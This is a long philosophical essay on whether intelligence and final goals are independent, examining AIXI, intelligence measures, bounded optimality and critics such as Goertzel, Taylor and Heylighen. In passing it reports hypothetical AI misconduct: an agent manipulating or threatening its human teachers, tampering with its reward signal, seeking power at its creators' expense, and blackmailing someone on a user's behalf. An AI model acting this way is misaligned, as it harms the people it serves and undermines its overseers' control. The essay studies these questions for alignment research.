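If the reward is the number of paperclips, the agent presses A, because it expects 2.4 paperclips from A and 0.8 from B. If the reward is the amount of help, it presses B, because it expects 1.6 units of help from B and 1.0 from A. Its beliefs about the wiring and its method of calculation are the same in both cases. Better information would also serve either goal. Checking the wiring before choosing would raise the expected number of paperclips from 2.4 to 3.2, or the expected units of help from 1.6 to 2.6.

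A goal can also combine paperclips and help. If a unit of help is worth two paperclips, A scores 2.4 + 2 = 4.4 and B scores 0.8 + 3.2 = 4.0, so the agent presses A. If a unit of help is worth three paperclips, B scores 5.6 and A scores 5.4, so the agent presses B. The agent that presses A holds a norm of helping people only weakly, because it gives up some help to get more paperclips.

The agent's choice doesn't always reveal its goal, either. If the weights were 0.65 and 0.35, A would be the better button both for paperclips (1.95 against 1.4) and for help (1.75 against 1.3), so seeing the agent press A wouldn't help an observer tell which goal it had.

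### A measure of intelligence that leaves the goal open

Hutter argues that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. This needs a measure of intelligence, and he and Shane Legg proposed one. They compared definitions from psychologists and settled on "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In symbols, the intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

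The sum runs over every environment μ whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simpler environments count for more. A computer can only approach the exact score by calculating for longer and longer, so building a practical test from it isn't straightforward, as Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

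This formula has no symbol for a goal. Each environment has its own rule for giving rewards, so adding up over environments also means adding up over tasks. Suppose two environments each have a weight of 1/1,000 and differ only in that one rewards making paperclips and the other rewards helping. A versatile agent that earns 0.9 in both adds 0.0018 to its score, while an agent that earns 0.9 for helping but refuses to make paperclips adds only 0.0009. Some environments reward cruelty, so an agent whose conscience stops it from being cruel also scores lower.

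Anyone who accepts this measure has already accepted much of the orthogonality thesis, because the top score goes to an agent that will do whatever brings reward. The measure may still be a good one, but AIXI's top score is not independent evidence that an agent can be intelligent without being moral.

The measure can also badly underrate agents with unusual final goals, which are the agents the orthogonality thesis is about. It counts only reward, so it shows how well an agent pursues one final goal. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes AIXI's "twin sister", an agent that makes the same calculations but picks the action with the lowest expected reward. It predicts and plans exactly as well as AIXI, yet gets the lowest possible score. The Mickey Mouse machine would also score badly wherever reward didn't help it make more shapes. By Bostrom's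 standard, skill at prediction and planning, both could be extremely intelligent.

### Armstrong's extreme case

Armstrong says the orthogonality thesis "seems trivially true" in the extreme case of AIXI. He treats every goal as a utility function to maximise. He says AIXI is better at this than any other agent, up to a finite constant, whichever utility function it is given. Every goal would then have a supremely intelligent agent that pursues it.

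This applies to moral goals too. Armstrong would turn a moral code made of rules into a utility function that gives 1 if the agent always makes the correct decision and 0 otherwise. An AIXI with that function would be just as capable as one built to maximise paperclips. The example therefore gives no reason to expect an intelligent machine to be wicked. But someone would still have to write a function that recognises correct decisions, and that would involve most of the difficulty of ethics.

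Armstrong acknowledges that these agents need an absurd amount of computing power. To extend his argument to machines that could exist, he imagines an AIXI-like super-agent that designs the real-world machine that would best achieve the super-agent's goal. He argues that if the super-agent could succeed, an intelligent machine with that goal is possible.

However, the best available machine for some goal might not be very good at achieving it. The machine also need not *share* the goal. A super-agent that wanted paperclips might do best to design a machine that wants to follow orders, and then order paperclips. The machine in Armstrong's thought experiment would then serve the goal without having it as a final goal, and the orthogonality thesis is about final goals.

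### What it would cost to run

Nobody can run AIXI, because its formula requires a sum over infinitely many programs, some of which never finish, and there is no general method for identifying those. Hutter describes AIXI's actions as "limit-computable", meaning that a computer could keep revising its answer and would eventually stop changing it, but nobody could know when it had.

Hutter deliberately leaves computing time out of the model. He illustrates this with RSA, a common encryption method that relies on the product of two large prime numbers. A spy who knows only the product would need an impractically long time to find the primes. But the program for finding them is short, so AIXI could learn to read the messages from very little experience. In this theory, an intelligent agent is one that makes the most of limited experience, however long the calculation takes.

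Hutter's computable substitute is AIXItl, where t is a limit on computing time and l is a limit on program length. It works by choosing among other programs:

1. Before it starts, it searches through all possible mathematical proofs up to a fixed length. It keeps only programs for which it finds a proof that they never overestimate their own expected reward.
2. It discards any program longer than l bits.
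3. In each cycle, it runs every remaining program for up to t steps. Each program produces an action and an estimate of the reward to come.
4. It takes the action that comes with the highest estimate.

There can be about 2^l such programs, and each may run for t steps, so a single decision takes on the order of t × 2^l steps. If l is 100 bits and t is one million, that is about 10^36 steps. A supercomputer that performed 10^18 steps a second would need roughly 40 billion years, about three times the age of the universe. A 100-bit program is also tiny, only about as long as twelve letters of text. AIXItl must also search for proofs, though only once. With proofs of 200 bits, that search would take something like 6 × 10^64 steps.

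Armstrong writes that computable variants such as AIXItl reach "comparable levels of efficiency" to AIXI, which is misleading as a claim about practical machines. Hutter proves that AIXItl is at least as good, by a standard based on programs' estimates of their own reward, as any program that stays within the time limit t and length limit l and has a short enough proof. But AIXItl itself uses about 2^l times as much computing time as it allows its competitors. It also passes over any program that acts very well but can't justify its actions with a high enough estimate. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a machine with a given amount of computing power could pursue any goal efficiently. Critics who think finite machines are different can accept the proof.

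Researchers have also built rougher approximations that do run. Hutter reports that one of them, MC-AIXI-CTW, learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules. The same program collected whatever points each game offered, which illustrates on a small scale how one learning method can serve different tasks.

### Why the starting weights matter

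The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, and therefore on the choice of universal machine U. This choice matters little for pure prediction, because translating programs from one universal machine to another adds at most a fixed number of bits, and enough evidence eventually outweighs a poor choice. Leike and Hutter show that AIXI has no guarantee that evidence will do this.

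Unlike a predictor, which finds out whether each prediction was right, an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, so it may never correct a false belief about an action it never tries. Leike and Hutter use this to construct a "dogmatic prior", a prior being a set of starting weights. They take any rule of behaviour that a computer could follow, such as "do nothing", and choose the weights so that AIXI begins almost certain that any departure from the rule leads to hell, meaning zero reward for ever. While AIXI follows the rule, it observes exactly what it would observe if there were no hell, so its belief in hell never weakens.

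Suppose the best possible future is worth 1, hell is worth 0, and AIXI assigns a 99 per cent probability to breaking the rule leading to hell. AIXI then expects at most about 0.01 from breaking the rule, even if doing so would in fact lead to the best possible future. It will follow the rule as long as it expects more than 0.01 from that. In a game of predicting zeros and ones, such an agent could get only a third of its answers right for ever, while tossing a coin would get half right.

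One of the paper's corollaries is titled "Some AIXIs are Stupid". The converse also holds. For any rule that a computer could follow, including doing nothing, there is a choice of U by which the rule is almost as intelligent as possible. Leike and Hutter also prove that every agent has one of AIXI's supposed virtues, which is that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This is because, for any agent, one can invent an environment that rewards exactly what that agent does and punishes everything else.

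These results came after Armstrong's paper and undermine his claim that AIXI beats every other agent up to a finite constant. AIXI does best on average over environments weighted by its own prior, which is nearly true by definition. Leike and Hutter reasonably regard the priors in their proofs as unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. More exploration can correct a bad prior, but it requires the agent to try actions that it has good reason to think are dangerous.

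None of this favours either side on the question of morality. A dogmatic prior would hamper an agent that wanted to help people just as much as it would hamper one that wanted paperclips. Such a prior could even produce good conduct. An AIXI that was nearly certain that killing leads to hell would refuse to kill, whatever its rewards were for, as long as it expected more than a little reward from a life without killing. But it would obey the norm only to avoid hell, without valuing the norm itself.

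### Reward, utility and the agent's record

In the two-button example, a designer can switch the agent from making paperclips to helping by changing what earns it reward, without changing the agent itself. AIXI as Hutter first defined it can therefore take on almost any *task*, but its only final goal is reward. When Armstrong writes of plugging in a utility function, he means a more general agent than Hutter's original.

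This matters for moral norms because an agent may be able to control the source of its reward. Hutter warned in 2003 that a sufficiently intelligent agent might increase its reward by manipulating or threatening its human teachers, or by tampering with the reward signal directly. He thought AIXI would probably not tamper with the signal, just as most people avoid hard drugs because of the long-term damage. The comparison isn't very reassuring, because drugs damage the person who takes them, while a machine with a secure power supply might be able to give itself the maximum reward for as long as it ran. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) is more pessimistic and says that AIXI would arguably seek power even at its creators' expense, whatever form of reward they chose.

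Wyeth and Hutter therefore generalise AIXI to maximise a utility function over its history, the full record of its actions and observations. This makes rewards optional. They prove that a best policy exists if the utility function is continuous, which roughly means that events in the very distant future can change its value only slightly. Their work supplies much of the mathematics that Armstrong's argument lacked.

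They also show that even an ideal agent can't have just any goal, by giving an example of a goal for which no best policy exists. An agent gets a reward of 1 − 1/t if it first presses a button in cycle t, so it gets 0.9 for pressing in cycle 10 and 0.99 for cycle 100. Waiting one more cycle is always better, but an agent that waits for ever gets nothing.

Armstrong's moral function fails the same condition if the agent runs for ever. A single wrong act after a million correct ones would change the utility from 1 to 0, so the function isn't continuous. A best policy might still exist, but Wyeth and Hutter's proof doesn't cover this case. A designer could make the function continuous by subtracting less for later offences, such as 1/2 for a killing in cycle 1, 1/4 for one in cycle 2 and so on. A killing in cycle 20 would then subtract only about a millionth. In any continuous version, sufficiently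 late killings would have almost no effect on the utility, which isn't what most people mean by a norm against killing. This problem doesn't arise if the agent has a fixed lifetime.

Some of AIXI's programs print results for a while and then stop, which researchers often interpret as a chance that the agent dies. Wyeth and Hutter describe an environment with a safe action that gives a reward of 1 and a risky action that gives a reward of 2 but has an even chance of killing the agent. If rewards count for half as much in each successive cycle, always choosing the safe action is worth 1 and always choosing the risky one is worth 2/3, so the agent chooses the safe action. Subtracting 3 from both rewards keeps the difference between them the same, but the safe action is now worth −2 and the risky one −1/3, so the agent chooses the action that could kill it. Wyeth and Hutter suggest treating the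 missing predictions as ignorance about what happens next instead of as death, though they admit that this doesn't by itself settle how pessimistic the agent should be.

The generalised agent still judges only its record, because it has no other access to the world, so it gives two worlds the same utility if they would produce the same record. Judging the record is better than pure reward, because the record includes the agent's own actions. A utility function could ignore any Mickey Mouse shapes that the agent sees after taping a poster over its camera. But someone would have to write a function that recognises every such trick, including ones that only a superintelligent machine would think of. Wyeth and Hutter have greatly widened the range of goals that an AIXI-like agent can have, but they haven't shown how to give it a goal about the molecules themselves.

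### Putting the agent inside its world

AIXI also stands outside the world it models. In Hutter's set-up, the agent and the environment are separate machines that exchange symbols, and neither has access to the other's internal workings. AIXI can learn that a certain action leads to less reward, but it can't model an action as changing the calculation it uses to make decisions. A real robot's actions can change or stop its own calculations. Hutter discusses a robot that works perfectly until its battery is nearly flat, then stops for good before it can learn that it needs to recharge. He concludes that such a robot would need some built-in abilities to survive.

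*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, including Hutter, 2025) makes the agent part of its world. Each of the agent's hypotheses describes a whole universe, including the agent itself, so the agent predicts its own actions as well as its observations. This matters when it meets agents like itself. In a prisoner's dilemma, for example, two players might get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. An agent that treats its choice as independent of the other player's will defect, because defecting scores more whatever the other player does. If it faces an exact copy of itself, both defect and get 1. The embedded agent treats its own choice as evidence of what its copy will choose, so it compares 3 with 1 and cooperates.

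The most general version of this agent is still an ideal. Meulemans and colleagues rely on "reflective oracles", a mathematical construction that lets idealised agents reason about one another without circular reasoning, so that the agent can consider universes containing agents as powerful as itself. Their result shows that AIXI's separation from the world is not essential to the theory, and that removing it can lead to more cooperation. But the embedded agent cooperates because it expects more reward from doing so. It would have less reason to cooperate with people if it expected their decisions to have little connection with its own, and two copies of a paperclip maker could use the same reasoning to make more paperclips together.

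## The objection that finite machines are not like AIXI

Any real machine will have limited memory and will have to act before it has considered everything. AIXI faces neither limit, so its ability to take on almost any goal may be poor evidence about real machines. Goertzel has pressed this objection since 2012. It requires only that some goals become harder than others to combine with high intelligence once computing power is limited. Christiano made a similar point in the comments on Yudkowsky's page, where he wrote that the only robust argument for the orthogonality thesis is that unbounded agents are probably orthogonal, and that this "doesn't speak to efficiency".

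### Probability theory with limited computing

AIXI holds its beliefs as probabilities, and there are two well-known arguments that every rational agent should do so. Bruno de Finetti argued from betting. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60 per cent chance of rain and also a 60 per cent chance of no rain. They should be willing to pay 60p for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains, and another 60p for one that pays £1 if it doesn't. If they buy both, they spend £1.20 and get £1 back, whatever the weather. Gamblers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and only someone whose beliefs obey the laws of probability is safe from it. Richard Cox argued instead from requirements on sensible reasoning, one of which is, roughly, that different routes to the same conclusion must lead to the same degree of belief.

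Goertzel called these arguments beautiful mathematics, but objected that only a mind with unlimited computing power could meet their conditions. For example, there are about 10^90 ways to answer 300 yes-or-no questions about the world, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. No machine could list them all, let alone give each a probability. A perfectly consistent reasoner would also have to be certain of the trillionth digit of pi before working it out.

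Muehlhauser replied that finite beings can approximate the ideal. He thought science had succeeded because it comes closer to ideal probabilistic reasoning than faith or tradition does. If he wanted a machine to have the most accurate possible picture of the world, he would build it from computable approximations of AIXI's methods. He agreed that no machine would ever run the ideal itself.

Goertzel answered that no theorem identifies the best way to reason when computing power is very limited. Even if a method is best for a mind with unlimited time, an approximation of it may not be best for a mind with little time. For example, someone crossing a road does better following the rule "wait until nothing is coming" than spending ten minutes calculating every car's path. Goertzel's own AGI design, OpenCog, did include a probabilistic reasoning engine and a component that favoured short programs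 for much the same reason AIXI does, but he treated these as useful tools among several.

Muehlhauser could reply that he means the ideal as a standard for judging methods, and that the rule about crossing roads is rational by that standard. He argued similarly when Goertzel doubted that training analysts to avoid cognitive biases would help them much, saying that if the training would harm the project, it would be irrational in his sense. This is a good defence of the ideal, but it doesn't show that conclusions about AIXI apply to real machines. The same standard can apply to a paperclip maker and a machine that helps people even if only one of them can come close to meeting it.

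### The cost of pursuing a goal

Before it acts, AIXI works out how every possible action would affect its goal. Goertzel pointed out that pursuing explicit goals takes far more computing than many other intelligent processes do. He therefore doubted that a highly intelligent machine could run on explicit goals alone, and expected it to rely partly on processes it never deliberated about. As these processes interacted with the world, the machine might drift away from some goals and towards others. Goertzel had a strong intuition that it would drift away from the Mickey Mouse goal. He admitted that he had no rigorous argument for this, and complained that Muehlhauser's institute had none for the opposite view.

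A real machine would plausibly need habits, but they wouldn't necessarily change its goals. A driver who absent-mindedly takes the road to work on a Sunday usually notices and turns round. A machine could likewise check from time to time whether its habits still served its goal. If the checks used 1 per cent of its computing power, they would be worthwhile for keeping the goal.

The loss of efficiency could be larger, though, if Christiano is right that keeping a large mind aimed at the outside world might take constant effort. One reason might be that some useful algorithms are naturally suited to optimising what a machine senses. He also suggested that a machine's goals may have to shape its behaviour even at fairly low levels of organisation, so that more complex goals mean slightly more work. The machine could store a complex goal indirectly, for example as a goal of achieving whatever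 someone has written in a certain envelope, but even that might be less efficient than having a very simple goal. He didn't claim to know the size of these losses, and he warned that it is easy to argue sloppily that one approach to AI is 10 per cent as effective as another when the true figure is 0.0001 per cent.

If Christiano's suggestion about complexity is right, limited resources favour simple goals. Goertzel's argument might then count against a moral machine more than against the Mickey Mouse machine he considers absurd.

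### The interdependency thesis

In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), Goertzel conceded that Bostrom's thesis might be true, but asked why anyone should care what is possible "in principle". He proposed a rival, the interdependency thesis, which holds that intelligence and final goals are "in practice highly and subtly interdependent". He meant that in the actual world, machines at different levels of intelligence will tend to have different goals.

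Goertzel's interdependency thesis is compatible with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. Suppose that half of all simple machines had a single fixed goal, but only one in a million superintelligent machines did. Intelligence and goals would then be closely related, as Goertzel claims, but a superintelligent machine with a single fixed goal would still be possible, as Bostrom claims. The interdependency thesis contradicts only the strongest reading of orthogonality, that the goals of real AGIs will have little or no connection to their intelligence.

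In *Superintelligence*, a long review of Bostrom's book of that name, Goertzel (2015) compared the orthogonality thesis to a possibility in physics. Classical thermodynamics allows someone's head to reassemble itself into a robotic three-headed chicken with a passion for the writings of Chairman Mao, but nobody spends much time worrying about it. The comparison illustrates his point about possibility well, but physicists can tell from their theory that the chicken is extremely unlikely, and nobody has such a theory for the Mickey Mouse machine.

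Yudkowsky can reply that his thesis needs only one possible agent for each goal and isn't a forecast. His more ambitious reply is that researchers can write down formulas for unbounded agents with any goal, and he knows of no reason why an agent that maximises worthwhile happiness should have a practical counterpart while a paperclip maker does not. According to his page, as of early 2017 the latest designs for agents that can reason about themselves needed computing time that grew roughly doubly exponentially with the size of the statements they considered. If the time were exactly 2^(2^n) steps, a statement of size 3 would take 256 steps and one of size 9 would take about 10^154. Someone who thinks every AI will come to value all sapient life must believe that researchers can make such designs efficient only for that one goal.

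This is a serious challenge to anyone who expects universal benevolence, but less so to Goertzel, who claims only that some combinations of intelligence and goals are much more likely than others. If limited resources do favour some goals, the advantage would show up as designs became more efficient, so it is not surprising that designs so far from practical use have revealed none.

Goertzel applied his thesis to Bostrom's example of a machine that only wants to calculate the decimals of pi. He thought a superintelligent machine was unlikely to have this goal because the task is too simple to need superintelligence. If somebody built such a machine and connected it to the real world, he thought, its original goal would probably be replaced by a "less idiotic" one. A reader of the dialogue objected that people can happily devote their lives to pi. They prove theorems about it, invent faster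 ways of calculating it and build supercomputers to do so, which takes many fields of science. The reader was right that a simple goal can occupy a very intelligent mind, but these people presumably also care about other things, such as their friends, so they aren't examples of intelligent minds that want *only* pi.

Muehlhauser suspected that the word "intelligence" was hindering the discussion and proposed "optimization power" instead, meaning roughly an agent's ability to make the world match its preferences, across a very broad range of preferences and environments. A machine with enormous optimization power and the goal of solving the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers, would be very good at solving it. Goertzel replied that a dog might similarly describe a human as an "eating and mating power", which would be partly true but would miss most of what people do.

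Neither reply settles much. Muehlhauser's definition already assumes that the same power can serve a very broad range of preferences, which is close to what Goertzel disputes. But if superhuman minds are as far beyond human concepts as Goertzel suggests, his prediction that they would find some goals stupid is also doubtful. Goertzel ended the exchange by saying that reason was "far weaker than intuition" on both sides.

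### Whether intelligence has levels

Bostrom's thesis is that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal. Goertzel objects that there may be no single sensible way to rank minds by intelligence. Suppose one machine is brilliant at proving theorems and hopeless at understanding people, and another is the reverse. Neither is obviously more intelligent, but the first would be better at working on the Riemann hypothesis and the second at comforting the bereaved. Goertzel suspects that even among minds that are highly intelligent by some reasonable definition, certain kinds would be very bad at working out how to achieve certain goals.

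*Orthogonality Is Expensive*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum about an argument by the researcher Beren Millidge, gives a reason to expect this based on the resources a machine needs. A specialised machine can work out once how to handle a recurring pattern, then reuse the answer. A machine that has to be ready for anything benefits less from such reuse. The post concludes that full generality requires prohibitive resources and that full orthogonality is only one end of a trade-off between generality and specialisation, with different designs at different points along it.

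This is a good objection to the idea of a mind like AIXI that can take any goal without otherwise changing. It is much weaker against the orthogonality thesis, since different kinds of mind could pursue different goals. A machine that specialised in everything useful for making paperclips might make them very efficiently. If specialisation is an advantage, it may make it easier for a machine to be indifferent to everything else.

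Muehlhauser's definition of intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization" suggests that agents could be ranked by what they achieve per unit of resources. A machine that solves 60 out of 100 problems in 100 hours of computing would then rank above one that solves 90 in 1,000 hours, because it solves 0.6 problems an hour rather than 0.09. Under this definition, intelligence no longer presupposes unlimited computing, and AIXI no longer ranks highest. Defenders of orthogonality could then no longer rely on AIXI and would need a new argument that very efficient agents can have almost any goal.

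The AI researcher Pei Wang defines intelligence as the ability to adapt while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. AIXI starts with too little knowledge but has unlimited computing power, so it isn't intelligent by this definition. That is a principled reason to be cautious about drawing conclusions from it. But Wang's definition doesn't determine what an intelligent machine would want. A machine that wanted only paperclips could still keep adapting its methods to new factories and metals while always short of time.

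### Taylor's obliqueness thesis

In *The Obliqueness Thesis*, Jessica Taylor, who used to work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks that greater intelligence tends to change a mind's values without leading all minds to the same ones. Her reason is that minds don't divide neatly into beliefs that improve with thought and values that stay the same. She therefore rejects both the "orthogonal" view, that a mind can become more intelligent without any change in its goals, and the "diagonal" view, that all minds come to share the same goals as they become more intelligent.

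Taylor's case rests partly on consistency, which takes a lot of computing. She expects simple agents to have inconsistent preferences and more intelligent agents to have fewer of them. An agent with circular preferences among three things, for example, might pay a penny for each swap and keep going round for ever, losing three pence each time. If she is right, intelligence and values aren't independent. But consistency restricts the form of a goal far more than its content. Yudkowsky told a reader who raised circular preferences that the arguments he knew of still worked if such preferences were ruled out, since both a friendly machine and a paperclip maker can be consistent.

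Taylor also argues that beliefs and values can substitute for each other. In the earlier example of two buttons, the agent gave straight wiring a probability of 0.8, and so expected 2.4 paperclips from button A and 0.8 from button B. A second agent could give each kind of wiring a probability of 0.5, but value a paperclip at 1.6 if the wiring is straight and 0.4 if it is crossed. It would score A at 0.5 × 3 × 1.6 = 2.4 and B at 0.5 × 4 × 0.4 = 0.8, the same as before. An observer who saw only their choices couldn't tell the two agents apart. Since beliefs clearly depend on intelligence, Taylor doubts that values can be independent of it.

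The two agents still differ. If the wiring is straight in eight out of ten such machines, the second agent's probabilities are wrong, and anyone can show this by opening the machines and counting, but no similar count could show that it values paperclips incorrectly. Taylor's argument is therefore stronger for beliefs that no evidence could test.

Taylor illustrates such beliefs with logical induction, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements by running a betting market among computer programs. It needs far too much computing to be practical, but unlike AIXI it can run on a computer. If a statement cannot be proved or disproved, the algorithm can end up giving it any probability. Its estimates still change as it runs, because they have to fit its other estimates, which are changing too. A mind whose values worked like this would revise them as it thought, but might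 not reach the same values as other minds. This is a coherent account of how values could be oblique, but Taylor has not shown that the values of real machines would work this way.

More intelligent minds also tend to describe the world in new terms, and a goal stated in the old terms may not fit. Taylor compares this to finding that a house has more rooms than its plan shows, connected differently, so that the plan fits only if distorted. A reader of Yudkowsky's page asks whether a paperclip maker might interpret its goal loosely once it learned that static electricity can hold sheets of paper together. The machine would have to decide whether a charged sheet was a paperclip, and its original goal might not specify the answer.

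A commenter asked Taylor why a limited agent's goals had to be achievable, when people often want things they can't get. Taylor replied that she meant something else. She said that an animal needs a fairly complex brain to live socially, so simpler animals are unlikely to have the values of social ones, and that animals that can't do mathematics won't value its beauty as mathematicians do. These are good examples of intelligence making new values possible, but they closely resemble Bostrom's own exception for minds too simple to hold a complicated goal. They don't show that intelligence makes simple values impossible, and mathematicians still have simple ones, such as enjoying sugar.

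Nobody knows how oblique the relationship between intelligence and goals is. Taylor thinks it is nearly diagonal, though she admits that the meaning of "nearly" is unclear. She put the angle at about 3 degrees, while another commenter guessed 60. The commenter also thought the weak form of orthogonality survived her arguments, and Taylor doesn't seem to disagree. She rejects the diagonal view mainly because something like a paperclip maker seems possible and coherent.

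### Values as a filter

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, by Francis Heylighen, explains why a limited mind might need values to think at all. A chess game with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns could go in about 4 × 10^88 ways. A 500-word answer with a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10^2000 forms. Even a computer that used every particle in the universe couldn't examine them all. Outside games and texts, there is no limit to what might happen next. In AI research, the frame problem is the difficulty of deciding what to ignore.

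Heylighen answers that evolution has given living things many shortcuts. When a berry tastes bitter, an animal spits it out without finding out whether it is poisonous or calculating how it would affect the animal's chances of survival. Following the psychologist Donald Campbell, Heylighen calls such mechanisms "vicarious selectors", because they take the place of natural selection without the animal having to die. They include pain, fear, curiosity and, in people, social norms. They often conflict, and no part of the brain combines them into a single utility function.

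On this account, values also determine what an animal notices and learns. Vision, for instance, picks out dangers and opportunities and ignores most of the background. Heylighen concludes that a machine with a single utility function and no such filters would face the frame problem again. To remove every obstacle to making paperclips, it would have to consider termites, sunspots and nesting birds. If it replaced wood with metal because of the termites, it would then have to deal with rust.

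This goes further than Goertzel's intuition, because it describes a mechanism that ties intelligence to values. But chess is a poor example for Heylighen's purpose. Chess programs can beat the best human players with winning as their only aim. They concentrate on promising moves and estimate how good the resulting positions are, so they don't have to examine 4 × 10^88 games. Programmers or training tune those estimates for winning. The filters are therefore instrumental, and the program doesn't need to value a strong position for its own sake.

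Heylighen acknowledges that rules of thumb reduce the search, but says they usually depend on the particular problem and may not work elsewhere. A general-purpose paperclip maker would need filters that worked for chemistry, politics and everything else that affected its plans. Finding such filters may well be difficult, but it isn't clearly impossible. The machine also wouldn't have to foresee every obstacle, just as people have built railways across continents without first listing everything that could go wrong.

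Heylighen thinks that language models avoid the frame problem by learning from human writing which words plausibly come next. What people write depends on both what they think is true and what they find acceptable, so the model picks up knowledge and values together. He writes that a model asked to design a system for maximising paperclip production would never suggest using human flesh as raw material. However, this part of his case depends on the model's training. Any machine with limited resources needs some filter on what it considers, but the filter would contain human values only because the model learned from human texts.

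One of Heylighen's own examples also shows that an AI can have a sense of relevance without being moral. He imagines an AI trying to help a user who is about to lose their job. It might look for incriminating evidence about the user's boss and use it for blackmail. Heylighen expects that developers can prevent this by training the model to reject unethical requests and methods, which he calls guardrails. But the blackmail plan is highly relevant to the user's problem, so the AI's sense of relevance wouldn't rule it out without that training.

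### The best program for a limited machine

There is a more exact way to ask what a limited machine can do with a given goal. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian (1995) suggested that AI is the study of bounded optimality. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program would do better on the same machine. In symbols, the best program is

```
l*  =  arg max  V(l, M, E, U)
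          l
```

Here M is the machine, E is its environment, U is the utility function, l is any program that M can run, and V is the expected utility of running l on M in E. V already accounts for time spent thinking, because a program that thinks for too long will act too late and get a lower score. Russell and Subramanian claimed that one can construct programs that are provably optimal in this sense, and they identified a class of designs for which the best arrangement can be found efficiently.

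As in the theory of AIXI, U can be any utility function. A machine with a fixed amount of memory can hold only finitely many programs, so at least one of them must get the highest score, whether U counts paperclips or measures human welfare. Part of the orthogonality thesis therefore holds without assuming unlimited computing power. But the best available program may still perform badly. For example, even the best program for a pocket calculator would make little progress on the Riemann hypothesis.

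Suppose a machine must choose one of 1,000 boxes. Each box has a score for paperclips and a separate score for how much its contents would help people, both random numbers between 0 and 1. The machine can read a paperclip score in one step, but needs 20 steps to work out a help score. It checks as many boxes as it has time for and takes the best. If it checks n boxes, its expected score is n/(n + 1).

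| Steps available | Boxes checked for paperclips | Expected paperclip score | Boxes checked for help | Expected help score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.990 | 5 | 0.833 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.999 | 50 | 0.980 |
| 20,000 | 1,000 | 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.999 |

With enough time, the machine does equally well at both goals, as AIXI would. With only 100 steps, it does noticeably worse at helping people than at making paperclips. The example shows that a machine can do equally well at two goals when it has unlimited time, yet do worse at one of them when time is short. It also shows how that disadvantage can shrink as machines get faster. It isn't evidence about which goals are harder for real machines, because one could just as easily choose numbers that make paperclips the harder goal.

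Russell and Subramanian also define a weaker property, asymptotic bounded optimality. Roughly, a program has this property if it would match the best program on sufficiently hard problems when run on a machine some fixed number of times faster. A similar allowance would make the orthogonality thesis easier to defend, because a paperclip maker and a helper could then count as equally capable even if one needed 20 times as much computing power. That difference might be decisive in a close race between machines, even if it would be trivial for a machine with no rivals.

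Bounded optimality also suggests a better version of Goertzel's point about explicit goals. The best program must score well on U, but it doesn't have to represent U or want it. On a small machine, a program with habits and simple preferences might score better than one that kept calculating utilities. If U is an animal's reproductive success, for example, the best program for its brain may be one that likes sweet food and fears heights. The best program for making paperclips on a limited machine might enjoy tidying up wire.

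Developers may therefore be able to choose what they reward but not the machine's final goals. Even if U measured human welfare, the machine might come to care about several things that usually accompanied human welfare in E. In a new environment, those things could stop accompanying it, just as a taste for sugar stopped being a reliable guide to good food once sweets were easy to buy. This supports Goertzel's doubts about machines with one explicit goal, but it gives little reason to expect that machines will be moral.

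### Which goals limited resources would favour

The objection shows that AIXI cannot be used as evidence about real machines. AIXI still refutes the claim that every possible mind must be moral, since one exception is enough, even if nobody could build it. But for machines that people could build, Armstrong has to rely on his separate arguments, which are less conclusive.

An optimist would also have to show that limited resources favour *human* values, and the critics mostly don't claim this. In his 2015 review, Goertzel partly agrees with a belief he attributes to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, that a superintelligence that can modify itself will most likely end up with goals that have little in common with human values. He disagrees mainly with the next step, that this would quite likely mean the end of the human race. He also argues that in a struggle between superintelligent machines, those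 that had to preserve a fixed utility function would probably lose to those that built the most powerful successors they could. This disadvantage would apply to a machine with a fixed commitment to human welfare as much as to the Mickey Mouse machine.

Taylor is even more pessimistic about preserving human values, and thinks aligning a superintelligence with people's current values is probably impossible. One commenter replied that alignment would matter as much as ever if superintelligent machines could end up with different values, only some of them acceptable to people. Taylor answered that it would matter less, because people would have less influence over the result. Heylighen is the most optimistic of the three. He says natural selection promotes selfishness and a drive for dominance, and he expects AI to be safer partly because it hasn't evolved that way.

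Limited computing resources may explain why a machine would have firm rules, but they don't explain why it would have rules against killing or breaking promises. A machine that refuses to consider any plan that involves killing has fewer plans to examine, which saves some computing. A rule against plans that involve anything blue would save computing in the same way.

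## The view that greater intelligence brings moral insight

Even if limited computing power does not give a machine moral norms, the machine might discover them. People discovered that the Earth goes round the Sun and that there are infinitely many prime numbers. If it is equally true that killing people for raw materials is wrong, a mind far more intelligent than any human should be able to discover that, and knowing it might stop the machine from killing them.

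### The argument and its premises

Written out in steps, the argument is as follows:

1. Some acts are right and others wrong, whatever anyone thinks about them.
2. A sufficiently intelligent mind would find out which are which.
3. A mind that sincerely judges an act to be right has some motivation to do it.
4. Therefore a sufficiently intelligent mind would have some motivation to act morally.

The conclusion depends on all three premises. Premise 1 is moral realism. If it is false, the machine can discover that people disapprove of killing, but there is no further fact about whether they are correct. Premise 2 contradicts moral scepticism, the view that nobody can know moral truths even if they exist. Premise 3 is moral internalism. Its opponents, externalists, think that someone can know what is right without caring about it.

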